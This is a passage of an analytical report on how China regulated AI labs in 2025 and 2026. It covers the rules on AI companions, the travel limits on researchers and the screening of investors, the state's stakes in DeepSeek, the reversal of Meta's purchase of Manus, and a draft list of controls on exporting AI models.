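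Regulators do punish leading companies, but more gently than smaller ones. ByteDance kept all three products running, while the company in Sichuan lost its only known product. This may be partly because large companies complete their filings and employ people to deal with regulators. None of these cases involved a penalty for a leading chatbot's political answers. Either the filters work well enough, or officials handle failures through unpublished instructions. Even the new maximum fine is tiny compared with Ant's 2023 fine.

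The main burden the rules place on a lab is probably the work of complying with them. Zhipu, the developer of ChatGLM, had to disclose its risks to investors when it sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Its prospectus warned of content censorship, data security and restrictions on military use, according to The Biggish's *Zhipu AI IPO prospectus flags compliance burden from six Chinese AI regulations*. Companies list almost every conceivable risk in such documents, so the warning shows that Zhipu took the rules seriously but not how much it spent on complying with them.

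### The draft rules on AI companions

AI companions, chatbots that act as a friend, a partner or a dead relative, are the best recent test of how the CAC makes rules and how companies respond. The CAC published draft rules for them on December 27, 2025. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) saw the draft as a significant expansion of Chinese AI governance, from protecting internet censorship to addressing wider social harms. Companies would have to remind users at login, every two hours and whenever they showed signs of dependence that they were talking to an AI, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Issues Draft Rules to Govern Use of Human-Like AI Systems* (2025).

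Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* explains that the draft exempted in-house tools and products for users abroad. The draft otherwise covered AI that imitated people and interacted with them emotionally, which could have meant a few companion apps or nearly every chatbot.

The draft also made it harder for companies to train their models on users' chats. Under the existing technical standard, they could do so by default as long as users could reach the opt-out switch within four clicks. The draft required separate consent. Chen He, who manages data compliance at a large securities firm, predicted in a commentary translated by ChinAI that AI companies would collectively object to the draft. Chen asked readers whether they would agree if Doubao showed them such a request as soon as they opened the app. Most would presumably refuse, and developers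 would lose a valuable source of training data.

### What changed in April

The CAC and four other agencies issued the final rules on April 10, 2026. Geopolitechs' *China Rolls Out Interim Regulations on AI Human-Like Interaction Services* (2026) translates them and compares them with the draft. The main changes were:

| Subject | December draft | April rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Services covered | Humanlike AI that interacts emotionally | Only "continuous" emotional interaction; customer service, work assistants, education and research are exempt if they avoid it |
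| Minors | Mainly parental consent and warnings | No virtual partners or relatives for anyone under 18 |
| Older people | No virtual relatives | Ban dropped |
| Users in extreme distress | A human must take over the conversation | Provider must offer help and contact a guardian or emergency contact |
| Training on users' chats | Separate consent for all chats | Separate consent only for sensitive personal information |
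| Penalties | Mainly warnings and orders to correct | Adds suspension of services and fines |

Companies got much of what they could have hoped for. The narrower scope leaves out most office and customer-service products, and the new consent rule lets developers keep using ordinary conversations. The consent rule may help companion apps less, because people tell a virtual partner a good deal about their health and sex lives, which Chinese law treats as sensitive.

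The CAC conceded very little on content. Training data must still comply with core socialist values, contrary to Jeffrey Ding's prediction. This probably adds little work for developers, because they already have to screen their data for the generative AI filing. The rules also repeat the usual political bans, from subversion to "historical nihilism", the Party's term for unwelcome accounts of its past. These bans apply even to a user's conversations with an AI partner.

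The final rules are stricter than the draft in some ways, since they ban virtual partners for minors and add fines. In 2023, by contrast, the CAC removed the fine from its generative AI draft.

### The companions disappear

Tencent removed custom agents from Yuanbao on June 30, 2026, according to Kieran Maynard's *China's Anthropomorphic-AI Rules and the Removal of Companion Chatbots*. In early July, ByteDance and Alibaba announced that they would also remove them from Doubao and Qwen. The Next Web's *ByteDance and Alibaba kill custom AI companions as China's new rules bite* (2026) reports that Qwen's humanlike agents would be removed on July 10 and Doubao's on July 15, the day China's rules on anthropomorphic AI took effect.

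The rules do not forbid companions for adults, so the companies went further than required. They also removed user-designed tutors and assistants, although the rules exempt education and work tools that avoid continuous emotional interaction. Doubao's notice mentioned only "product function adjustments". Lv (2026) reports in *ByteDance, Alibaba Rile Users With End to Human-Like AI Agent Features* that developers did not know how to comply because the authorities had not yet published specific standards or implementation plans.

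A freeze on new users would have worried AI companies more than the small fines. Any character that Doubao's users had invented could have become a teenager's virtual partner. To keep this one feature, ByteDance would have had to work out users' ages and watch for signs of dependence across an app with hundreds of millions of users. Removing it was much safer, at least until the standards came out.

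Users had little time to prepare. Fu (2026), in *'I still miss him'*, interviewed Li Linlin, a 24-year-old who had exchanged about 700,000 words with an AI boyfriend over two years and cried for days after losing him. Some users deleted the apps in protest, and others urged people to call the companies and the authorities. Some parents were relieved, according to Just Security. The new rules give users a right to copy their chat records, but that right took effect on the day Doubao's companions stopped working. The Next Web's *Doubao's AI companions are gone* reports that ByteDance kept the old chats readable until October 15, while Qwen's users had no similar period to read theirs.

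Angela Huyue Zhang told Fu that the government had a strong incentive to act because of the psychological harm that such chatbots had done in the United States, where several young people killed themselves after talking to AI companions. The rules fit this explanation, since they deal at length with self-harm, dependence and minors. Many Chinese suspected instead that the government wanted young women to give up virtual boyfriends and have children. That fits the rules less well, because they don't refer to China's policy of raising the birth rate and they apply equally to virtual girlfriends.

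Zhang also doubted that the rules would do lasting damage to the companion business, because companies were already working on alternatives. Analysts whom Lv cites expected companies to move risky features from their main apps into separate ones that could meet the new requirements more easily. ByteDance did this at once, directing Doubao's users to Maoxiang, one of the three products the CAC had penalized in April.

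## Supervision of labs through talks, travel limits and shareholdings, 2025 and 2026

China's published AI rules mostly concern what a service shows its users. They do not cover whether the people who built it may travel abroad, who may buy shares in the lab, or where its holding company may be based. Officials have become more interested in these questions since January 2025, when DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou, released its R1 model and showed that a Chinese lab could compete with American ones while using less computing power.

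Most of the evidence comes from news reports that quote unnamed sources. Company registers and stock-exchange filings confirm much about who owns DeepSeek, but they can't show who needs permission to travel.

### Passports and trips abroad

At the start of March 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, but had not banned them from going. Later that month The Information, an American technology news site, reported that some DeepSeek employees had given up their passports.

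It is unclear who decided that DeepSeek staff should hand over their passports. The Asia Business Daily's *Confiscation of Employees' Passports, Ban on Overseas Travel* first attributes the confiscation to the Chinese government, then says that DeepSeek's parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, took passports from key research staff. The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns* leaves open whether the restrictions came from the company or the authorities. A company with valuable trade secrets might impose such restrictions on its own initiative, so the 2025 reports are weak evidence of state supervision.

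The evidence of official involvement became stronger in May 2026, when Bloomberg reported in *China said to expand travel curbs to top AI talent* that government agencies had begun requiring some AI specialists at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get approval before going abroad. Previously, some engineers only had to report their travel plans. Bloomberg's unnamed sources said the agencies chose people, including founders, researchers and executives, for their importance to the country, regardless of rank or employer. The sources did not identify the agencies or say how many people the agencies had notified. The industry ministry, Alibaba and DeepSeek did not respond to Bloomberg's questions.

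In September, Bloomberg reported that the travel limits now also covered some relatives. According to a summary of the report by the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives needed Beijing's permission even for short trips. This may be because executives are more likely to come back if their families have to stay behind.

Officials may also have gained a published legal basis that month. The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) reports that on September 15 China introduced sweeping travel restrictions, including exit bans on people considered a danger to the country's industry or technology. The arrangement that Bloomberg's sources described differs from these bans because it requires people to ask permission to travel even if nobody suspects them of anything.

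These travel limits have a precedent in the state sector, where companies commonly hold their senior executives' passports and the government has long restricted travel by nuclear scientists and prominent academics. Bloomberg considers it unusual to extend such limits to private firms. The fintech crackdown offers no obvious model for them. Regulators summoned Ant's managers to change how the company did business, and Ant's loans, licences and customers would have stayed in China even if the managers had left. An AI researcher who leaves can take valuable knowledge to a foreign competitor.

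### Who may invest

The Information also reported in March 2025 that officials in Zhejiang, the province where DeepSeek's parent company is based, were screening DeepSeek's potential investors before they could meet the company's management. Firstpost, relaying the report, wrote that the government now had a say in who could invest. All of this rests on The Information's unnamed sources, so coverage in other outlets adds no independent support.

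If the report is right, officials didn't need a power to veto investments, because investors who couldn't get a meeting would not make an offer, leaving no refusal to dispute. The screening probably had little effect on DeepSeek at first, because it had no outside investors and didn't start looking for any until April 2026.

When DeepSeek raised money from investors, it screened them itself. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, insisted on knowing the real identity of the people and companies behind every fund, according to 陈 (2026), in *DeepSeek完成500亿元创纪录融资，交易架构设计特殊*, a Chinese account of a report by The Information. The stated purpose was to keep shares from going to unknown owners. Such checks would also suit officials worried about hidden foreign money, but there is no direct evidence that officials asked for them.

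Reported plans to limit funding for other labs are even less certain. In July 2026, one unnamed person told Reuters that officials had raised possible new restrictions on who could fund Chinese AI start-ups. They did so in the commerce ministry's meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), according to the story carried by The Straits Times, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). Bloomberg had reported in May that Beijing had moved to limit American investment in sensitive technology firms after Meta bought the Chinese-founded start-up Manus.

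Financial regulators had also controlled where Ant's money came from, but they used a published rule, the 30 percent requirement for joint loans, to make Ant bear more of the risk. The AI measures, as reported, concern who the investor is.

### Pressure on offshore structures

StepFun and Moonshot, two of China's better-known AI start-ups, both built their businesses using a variable interest entity (VIE) structure, under an offshore holding company. The law does not ban this structure, but a Chinese company must file with the China Securities Regulatory Commission before selling shares in Hong Kong. Since early 2026, companies with VIEs have found it hard to predict whether the commission will accept their filings.

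Caixin's *In Depth* (2026) reports that of 470 filings under the current listing system by April 17, only 28, or 6 percent, involved a VIE. The commission cleared one such company, Manycore Tech, on February 12 and no others in the following two months. These figures give a company planning to list a reason to avoid having a VIE. They don't prove that the commission was blocking VIEs, since they omit companies that gave up before filing and those that never needed one.

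StepFun acted first, turning its main Shanghai company into a joint-stock company, which can list directly in Hong Kong, on April 3. It had its own reason to drop the VIE, because its state-linked investors in Shanghai would have needed official approval to move their holdings offshore.

Moonshot had a harder choice because it had raised more than $2.2 billion offshore from investors including Alibaba, Tencent and the venture firm HongShan. Its founder, Yang Zhilin, owned 79 percent of the Chinese company on paper, but the investors held their stakes through the offshore structure. To dismantle that structure, Moonshot would have to renegotiate the investors' rights to sell or redeem their shares and move employees' stock options. Caixin estimates this would take six to twelve months, plus time for official reviews.

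Another lab, MiniMax, had shown that a VIE could still work when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 with a Cayman Islands holding company. On April 1 the law firm King & Wood Mallesons advised AI companies against rushing to dismantle such structures in response to market sentiment. The firm would have had little reason to give this advice unless some companies were considering spending a lot of money to meet a requirement that nobody had published.

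The same commission cleared Ant's listing in 2020, joined the talk that preceded the listing's suspension, and wrote the measures that the Shanghai exchange cited when suspending it. The commission is the clearest institutional link between the informal supervision of fintech and that of AI labs. The timing of this supervision has changed, though. Ant learned from a published decision, two days before trading was due to start, that it could not list, whereas StepFun began to reorganize while still preparing its application.

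### Golden shares in the platform companies

State entities have held small stakes in subsidiaries of ByteDance and Alibaba, two of the largest AI developers, since before the companies offered chatbots to the public. The stake in ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary is 1 percent, and state entities took similar stakes in subsidiaries of Weibo in 2020 and Alibaba in January 2023. Weibo has told its American investors that its state shareholder can appoint a director and veto certain decisions about content and fundraising.

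A state director can learn of a decision before the company carries it out, and can object without sending an official letter. Public registers record the shareholding and the board seat, but not what the director says in meetings. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether ByteDance's state director has ever influenced the company's chatbot, Doubao.

The Chinese government first used golden shares to control online media. The holder of ByteDance's golden share is linked to the CAC, and the golden share in Weibo carries a veto over content. State companies also bought into Ant's businesses during its rectification, but they took larger stakes, of 10 percent or more, partly to supply capital that Ant's consumer lender needed.

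### How much of DeepSeek the state owns

DeepSeek raised outside money twice in 2026. It has not published the terms, but the register of companies shows the shareholders, and press reports supply the amounts:

| | First round | Second round |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completed | June 2026 | October 2026 |
| Total raised, billion yuan | about 51 | about 105.5 |
| From Liang himself | about 20 | none reported |
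| From Tencent | about 10 | about 10 |
| From CATL, a battery maker, and related funds | about 5 | about 10 |
| Value of DeepSeek afterwards, billion yuan | about 351 | about 615 |
| Stake of the investors' partnership after the round | 8.52% | 17.27% |
| State investors' share of the money | 2% | 27% |
| Outside investors reported to have votes | the national AI fund | none |

The first valuation can be checked against the price one investor paid. Caixin's *DeepSeek Reaches $52 Billion Valuation in Round Backed by Tencent, CATL* (2026) reports that Anhui Korrun, a luggage maker, disclosed its indirect investment to the stock exchange. According to 证券时报's *DeepSeek完成首轮融资 多家A股公司间接参股*, Korrun paid 40 million yuan for 0.0114 percent of DeepSeek, which implies a valuation of about 351 billion yuan.

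The register also lists the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, a central government fund, as the direct owner of 0.28 percent. At Korrun's valuation, that stake would have cost 980 million yuan. *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (郑, 2026) gives the same sum, so the stake's size and price are both fairly certain.

The fund's rights are less well documented. According to The Information's sources, the other outside investors had to invest through a partnership that Liang managed. They could not sell for five years and had no vote in DeepSeek, but they would receive financial information and could invest again in later rounds. The sources said only the national fund invested directly, could vote and was free to sell earlier. Reuters could not immediately verify these terms, according to The Standard. The register supports the account of how the investments were structured,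 since it lists the fund as a shareholder of DeepSeek itself and puts Tencent, CATL and the rest inside the partnership. It doesn't record lock-up periods or special rights.

The fund can vote, but its 0.28 percent of the shares is too small to decide an outcome. The reports do not mention a board seat or a veto for the fund, so its stake is not a golden share in the usual sense. The fund still got terms that Tencent did not get with ten times as much money. This suggests that Liang either could not easily refuse the fund or wanted a state shareholder as protection.

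State companies invested far more in the second round. *DeepSeek千亿融资细节曝光* (杨, 2026) relays the 27 percent figure from The Information. The register gives a similar result. *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (杨, 2026) lists each investor's share of the second partnership, and the shares of China Mobile, China Telecom, Citic Securities, a fund linked to the insurer China Life, and two vehicles linked to the investment bank CICC add up to about 25 percent.

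The second partnership owns 17.27 percent of DeepSeek, so the state's 27 percent share of the partnership amounts to about 4.7 percent of the company. The new shares diluted the national fund's stake to about 0.23 percent, if it bought no more. By this count, the state owns roughly 5 percent of DeepSeek, but its reported voting rights cover less than 0.25 percent.

The true total is slightly higher, because state money also reached the first round through private funds. A provincial fund in Zhejiang, for example, owns about 7 percent of an investment vehicle that held 0.83 percent of DeepSeek, which gave it an indirect stake of about 0.06 percent. Several state banks hold indirect stakes through a national environmental fund.

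### Liang's control of the company

*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), an account of an AI conference in Shanghai in July, calls DeepSeek "partially state-owned". This is literally true, but misleading about who makes the decisions. A company 99 percent owned by Liang runs both investor partnerships, according to *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？* (刘, 2026). Even if every outside investor could vote, together they would have less than a quarter of the votes.

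*DeepSeek Founder Injects Own Funds to Lift Chinese AI Firm's Registered Capital* (Liu) reports that Liang raised his direct stake in DeepSeek from 1 to 34 percent in April, before any outside money arrived. In July he had the company pause the second round. People familiar with the talks told Bloomberg that he was partly annoyed about online posts that claimed to quote his private remarks to investors (Fan and Li, 2026, *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*). Investors who asked for better terms in that round were mostly told that there was nothing to negotiate. One state-owned investor stayed out because its rules did not allow it to join such a structure.

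Cheng and Lim similarly find that founders often keep running AI companies in which the state holds a minority stake. Graylin and colleagues report that central and local governments both want shares in AI start-ups, but that companies planning to expand abroad often resist state investment because a state shareholder can put off foreign customers.

However, ownership is a poor measure of the state's influence over a lab. If the reports are right, officials can decide whether DeepSeek's researchers may attend a conference abroad, even without owning shares in the company.

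### Why labs follow unpublished instructions

Window guidance works on companies that will later need something from the government. DeepSeek is preparing to list on Shanghai's STAR Market and reportedly aims to file its prospectus by the end of 2026. The exchange and the securities regulator must approve the listing, and it could be stopped suddenly, as Ant's was in 2020.

Labs also need permits, most importantly the CAC's generative AI filing, and the CAC can open inquiries. In September 2026 it was looking into suspicions that DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed users' queries to Claude, an American model, according to a Gizmodo report that InternetUA cites.

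Labs also depend on the government for access to computing power. Graylin and colleagues found that Chinese labs still train their best models largely on advanced Nvidia-class chips, which they use through partners abroad. These arrangements send data and money across the border, so they can continue only while Beijing allows them. Local governments offer AI companies office space, some computing resources and access to city and provincial leaders. Companies often describe access to these leaders as the most valuable help, and they risk losing it if they ignore a leader's request.

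The state-owned companies China Mobile and China Telecom now own part of DeepSeek's second partnership and sell cloud services to businesses that might use DeepSeek's models. Graylin and colleagues think DeepSeek's valuation depends partly on an expectation of long-term state support. If so, even a rumor of official displeasure could cost its investors billions of yuan.

Ant withheld its loan data until it needed several licences at once, which shows the combined effect of these dependencies.

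### What the method costs

Someone who receives an unpublished instruction can't look up its limits and has none of the protections that China's licensing law gives applicants. An engineer whose employer tells them verbally that a trip has been refused has, in practice, nothing to challenge in court. Bloomberg points out that the travel limits may make it harder for Chinese labs to recruit, and may push ambitious engineers to move abroad earlier in their careers, before anyone considers them important enough to keep in China.

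Being vague also has disadvantages for the government. At the Shanghai conference, heads of labs said officials had not pressed them to stop releasing their models' weights. Less than two weeks earlier, Reuters had reported that officials were discussing limits on foreign access to the most advanced models, including open ones. Graylin and colleagues offer three possible explanations: the labs had not been told, officials disagreed among themselves, or the planned limits were narrower than a general move to closed models. A published draft would have settled the matter, and companies could have commented on it, as they did with the generative AI measures in 2023.

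Even Ant's supervision was more open than the labs'. The PBOC published its demands after the talks with Ant, so other companies could read what regulators objected to and change their own businesses. Labs have no comparable account of what officials want from DeepSeek or Moonshot, so they have to learn from news leaks and each other.

### Steering companies earlier

Ant was already so large when regulators summoned its managers that officials had to restructure it while it kept operating, which took more than two and a half years. Officials were reportedly screening potential investors in DeepSeek by March 2025, about a year before the company began to seek outside money.

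This would be a sensible lesson to draw from fintech, since it is much easier to influence who buys a company's shares than to make the owners give them up. But no official is known to have described it as a lesson from fintech, and rivalry with the United States explains much of the timing. Officials reportedly acted on travel and investors within weeks of R1's success, when Chinese AI labs suddenly had secrets that foreigners might want.

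Early steering can spare companies a long restructuring, as the two start-ups with VIEs show. StepFun could reorganize in April 2026 with the help of state investors who were already in China. By then, Moonshot had raised $2.2 billion offshore through a structure Chinese technology companies had used for years, and it faced up to a year of negotiations to undo it.

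## Foreign deals and model exports come under formal approval, 2026

Moonshot still had time to renegotiate with its investors. Manus, another start-up founded in China, had already moved to Singapore and agreed to sell itself to the American company Meta when Chinese officials stepped in. They undid the sale with a formal prohibition. Less than six months later, new rules on overseas investment were in force and the government was consulting on export controls for AI models.

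### How officials undid the Manus sale

Manus makes an AI agent, a program that can carry out a long task, such as researching and writing a report, without step-by-step instructions. It attracted a lot of attention in spring 2025. The Chinese magazine article *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026) reports that the company moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore that summer. In December Meta announced that it would buy Manus for $2 billion to $2.5 billion and use its technology in products such as the Meta AI assistant.

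Within two weeks, several Chinese agencies had started a joint investigation. People familiar with the matter told Reuters, in a story carried by The Straits Times, that officials were also investigating whether other AI start-ups that had moved abroad had broken export control laws. On April 27, 2026, the NDRC's office for the security review of foreign investment prohibited the purchase and told the companies to withdraw from it. In August, Manus announced that the sale was off and that it was independent again.

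The office's powers come from the Foreign Investment Law of 2019 and from measures that the NDRC and the commerce ministry issued in December 2020. A foreign buyer must report a deal before carrying it out if the deal would give it control of a Chinese company in a field such as key technologies. If the office prohibits a deal that the parties have already carried out, they must dispose of the shares or assets by a deadline and restore the situation that existed before the deal. The law makes these decisions final, which lawyers generally take to rule out an appeal.

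Manus was based in Singapore by then, but the measures also apply to indirect investments in China, and anyone who buys a foreign parent company gets control of its Chinese subsidiaries. Agentic Phenomenology's *China AI* (2026), an online digest, names two Beijing companies that remained affiliated with Manus after the move. It also reports that the NDRC cited the export catalogue and the rules on sending data abroad, but the digest is a weak source for this, and 荣 mentions neither.

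Chinese officials could not have seized a Singapore company from an owner in California, but Meta and Manus both had good reasons to comply. Meta earns billions of dollars a year from Chinese companies that advertise to foreign customers, and Manus had founders and staff with ties to China. Reversing the sale could return the shares but could not undo whatever Meta's engineers had already learned about the technology, so officials who wanted to keep such technology in China needed to act before a sale.

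### Rules on investment abroad

In early June the State Council issued its Provisions on Overseas Investment, which cover overseas deals that involve Chinese investors, technology, data or national security. The rules took effect on July 1. They apply to Chinese investors investing abroad, unlike the security review that stopped Meta, which covers foreign investment in China. A start-up that followed Manus's route could now run into trouble when it moved to Singapore, before it had a foreign buyer.

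According to 荣, these provisions control what AI companies do, including where they move and who owns them, while the export list that followed in October identifies the technologies the state wants to protect. The State Council's involvement gives officials a higher-ranking legal basis than ministry rules could.

The provisions came out about five weeks after the Manus decision. That is very little time to write new rules, so the State Council had probably started on them before April. The Manus case may have made them stricter or sped them up, but it is unlikely to have been the original reason.

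### The meetings about foreign access

In June, the commerce ministry also began meeting Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss whether to limit foreigners' access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. NDRC officials attended. Two of Reuters' sources said the limits could apply to open models, whose weights anyone can download, as well as closed ones. One said officials had talked about making any leak or theft of proprietary AI technology an offence under the national security law. The limits on access might apply only to future models.

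OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips* summarizes a separate, more detailed press report. Officials asked about limiting foreign downloads of model weights and transfers of important training data, but would still let customers abroad use the models as a service. They also wanted to stop Western companies from buying promising start-ups, the problem that the Manus case had raised.

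At that point the only written proposal was unofficial, as Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* points out. It came from a roundtable of legal experts in May, and an official journal of the Supreme People's Court published a summary. The participants proposed three tiers of open-source AI. Basic tools would need only a simple filing, while more advanced technology would go through a security review. The most sensitive frontier models would be barred from public release or offered only inside China.

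In June the Trump administration had given Beijing an example by ordering Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its most advanced models, Fable and Mythos. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone until the government relaxed the order. Two of Reuters' sources said Chinese officials were deeply worried that Washington might use Mythos to attack weaknesses in Chinese software. If so, Beijing would have an obvious reason not to give away a Chinese model with similar abilities.

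### What the draft list covers

In Announcement No. 48, published on October 16, 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. Of these, 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and 5 biotechnology. The ministries have revised the catalogue several times since 2001. The previous revision, in July 2025, added methods of making lithium-ion batteries, according to CSET's translation, *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export*. In an official Q&A, a commerce ministry spokesperson described the proposed changes as routine and not aimed at any country.

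The draft would prohibit exports of 14 of the 40 technologies and require a licence to export the other 26. Under the existing State Council regulation on technology trade, a company seeking a licence first applies to the commerce ministry, which normally has 30 working days to decide. The company may start substantive negotiations with the foreign partner only after the ministry approves. After signing a contract, it applies for the licence itself, which can take another 15 working days. A company in Manus's position would therefore need the ministry's approval before negotiating.

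The table combines the ministry's examples with the more detailed account by 荣:

| Technology | Export prohibited | Licence required |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models, by training data | Trained on China's "core data" | Trained on "important data" |
| Models, by capability | – | At least 10²⁶ operations of computation, at least 2 trillion parameters, or a place in the world's top ten |
| Agents | High-performance agents mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work | Agents above set limits, such as planning 20 or more steps or using 200 or more outside tools, with minimum success rates |
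| Cybersecurity | AI that generates and mutates malicious code | AI that helps find software vulnerabilities |
| Computing clusters | – | Certain technologies for clusters of 10,000 or more AI chips |

"Core data" and "important data" are categories from the Data Security Law of 2021. Core data, the more sensitive of the two, concern national security and the most vital parts of the economy. Neither test depends on the model's size.

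A model needs to meet only one of the three capability tests. The first, 10²⁶ operations, is less strict than it may seem. A common estimate of training computation is six operations for each active parameter and each token, or piece of text, in the training data. DeepSeek's V3 model of December 2024 uses 37 billion of its parameters at a time, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

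That is about a thirtieth of the threshold. Newer models take more computation, but Chinese labs keep the amount down by designing theirs to activate only a small part of the network for each token. The parameter test counts the whole network, so large models of this type are more likely to reach its threshold before the computation threshold.

The ranking test is the hardest to apply. Neither the ministry's spokesperson nor 荣 specifies which ranking counts, and leaderboards often disagree. A model could also fall out of the top ten just because American companies had released better ones. This would make sense if the purpose is to protect technology that foreigners cannot easily get elsewhere. But a company negotiating a licence deal over several months might not know whether it would need permission at the end.

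### Three models under the thresholds

荣 applies the tests to several Chinese models. Three of them show how much depends on whether a lab has published its weights:

| Model | Parameters | Test met | Weights published? | Effect of the draft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | More than 2 trillion | Parameters | Yes, in an open version | Little effect on the open version |
| ERNIE 5.0 (Baidu) | More than 2 trillion | Parameters | No | Licence needed to transfer it abroad |
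| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | Top ten | Yes, in full | Little effect |

ERNIE 5.0 is the only one of the three that the draft would clearly restrict. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is too small to meet the parameter test, but it ranks high enough to meet the third test. It would still be exempt because the draft excludes technology already public through open-source release or academic papers. DeepSeek has put the complete weights online under a licence that lets almost anyone use and change them, so China could not use an export control to get them back.

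The exemption covers only the technology a developer has published. A lab that releases a model's weights may keep its training code, data and other methods private. If a foreign company tried to buy DeepSeek, it would want those too, and the ministries could still object to their transfer.

Future open models would not be public until their developers released them. The spokesperson said officials would issue automatic licences for such releases almost as soon as a company reported the export. The same simplified treatment would apply to Chinese companies' own computing centers abroad, joint research with foreign resources and work on international standards. Cooperation among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization would get further support.

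An automatic licence would place little burden on a lab, but officials would learn about a powerful model before foreign users could download it. They could also make the licensing procedure stricter later, as they had done with some filings.

### Online access is not an export

The draft does not restrict foreigners' use of Chinese models through programming interfaces, websites, apps or online business software. It also leaves out small models that run on a user's own device. The spokesperson said the test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. When someone abroad asks a question through an app, the model's weights can stay on the company's servers. The company exports the technology if it installs the weights on a foreign customer's computers or in its own cloud abroad, though it would qualify for an automatic licence when using its own cloud.

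The commerce ministry said the controls were partly meant to prevent misuse, such as AI that writes and alters malicious software on its own, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). This aim explains the bans on particular cyber tools better than the treatment of general models, because a hacker can misuse a model through a website or download an open one. The exemptions fit better with two other aims, keeping unpublished know-how in Chinese hands and letting companies keep winning foreign customers. DeepSeek and Alibaba owe much of their popularity abroad to online access and open releases, and the draft does little to restrict either.

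It is also much milder than the limits officials reportedly discussed in July, which might have covered downloads of open weights. *TechRepublic's China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* reported at the time that people in the industry had warned regulators about tighter controls. Two lawyers from Beijing Dacheng who took part in the consultations later said officials had changed some of the AI items after a first draft, and the published version reflected many of the companies' concerns. Most of the bargaining therefore seems to have happened before publication, unlike with the 2023 generative AI rules.

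### Registration begins before the list is final

The public had until November 15 to comment, but one part of the announcement took effect at once. Since October 16, companies have had to register with the commerce ministry before exporting any of the 40 technologies, including exports they had begun but not completed. The ministry based this duty on the Foreign Trade Law. A company must register when:

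- it transfers ownership of the technology abroad, for example by selling a patent
- it licenses technology in China for use abroad
- the owner or actual controller of technology in China becomes a foreign party
- the ministry specifically requires it to register

The third item closely describes the Manus problem. When a foreign company buys a start-up, it gains control of the technology even if the engineers stay where they are and no files cross a border on the day of the sale. Ting Peng, a trade lawyer, says the registration duty could therefore affect investments and corporate deals as well as ordinary technology transfers, according to China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026). The fourth item lets officials add cases by notice, so a company can't be sure from the announcement alone that it has no duty to register.

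Exporters have to judge for themselves whether the list covers their technology. They then report the recipient, the destination country, the intended use and the value of the deal. On paper, they have to provide this information but don't have to ask for permission.

The first reported registrations sounded more like approvals. On October 22 Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights". *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) notes that neither company immediately replied to Reuters' request for comment. A company would not gain any rights from registering if registration were only a report. The account may have worded this loosely, or officials may have been treating registration as a licence within a week of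 introducing it.

Little changed for users abroad. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) points out that they could already use both companies' models. The announcement was probably meant to reassure foreign developers who had read about export controls and were wondering whether to build on Chinese models. It also showed other labs that they could register without delaying their business by months.

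No final list appears to have come out by early December 2026. Until one takes effect, the draft's thresholds determine which companies have to register, but don't require them to get a licence.

### Was this another Ant case?

The Manus case resembles the suspension of Ant's share listing in 2020. Each company had announced a very large transaction and had reason to think that its legal structure would allow it. Officials then intervened, and broader rules followed within months. The details differ a good deal:

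| | Ant | Manus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transaction | $34.5 billion share sale | Sale to Meta for $2 billion to $2.5 billion |
| Timing of the decision | Two days before trading | About four months after the announcement |
| Method | Regulatory talk, then a decision by the stock exchange | Formal prohibition after a security review |
| Main agencies | Four financial regulators | NDRC, with other agencies in the inquiry |
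| Apparent concern | Banks' losses on loans that Ant arranged | Technology from China passing to an American company |
| Rules that followed | 30 percent rule for joint loans | Overseas investment rules and the draft export list |

Ant's planned share sale was about fifteen times as large as the Manus deal, and officials stopped it before the public could buy shares. The Manus deal had already gone through, so they had to reverse it. They also required Ant to rebuild its business, while Manus only had to separate from its new owner.

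Neither case is likely to be the only source of the rules that followed it, because officials had probably begun work on some of them earlier. 荣 still thinks the Manus case played an important part in turning AI export control into a formal system. The requirement to register changes of control supports this view. The commerce ministry's explanation of the draft mentions neither Manus nor Ant.

None of the four regulators that summoned Ant led the Manus review or wrote the export list. The commerce ministry also had a closer precedent of its own, having already used export law to gain a say over a technology company's sale. In August 2020, about two months before regulators stopped Ant's listing, the Trump administration was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business. The commerce and science ministries added recommendation algorithms to the export catalogue that month, so ByteDance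 needed China's permission to include TikTok's algorithm in a sale.

American practice is another likely source. In 2019, because of security concerns about users' data, the US government made the Chinese company Kunlun agree to sell the dating app Grindr, which it had fully taken over the year before. The 10²⁶ threshold also appeared in the Biden administration's export framework of January 2025, which controlled the weights of closed models above that level and exempted published ones. The Chinese draft is nearly the same on these two points, although Yuyuan Tantian contrasted it with that framework. Before the draft, Chinese researchers had called the management of the export catalogue "weak" and proposed three tests modelled on American controls, according to a summary on the website Personal Learnings.

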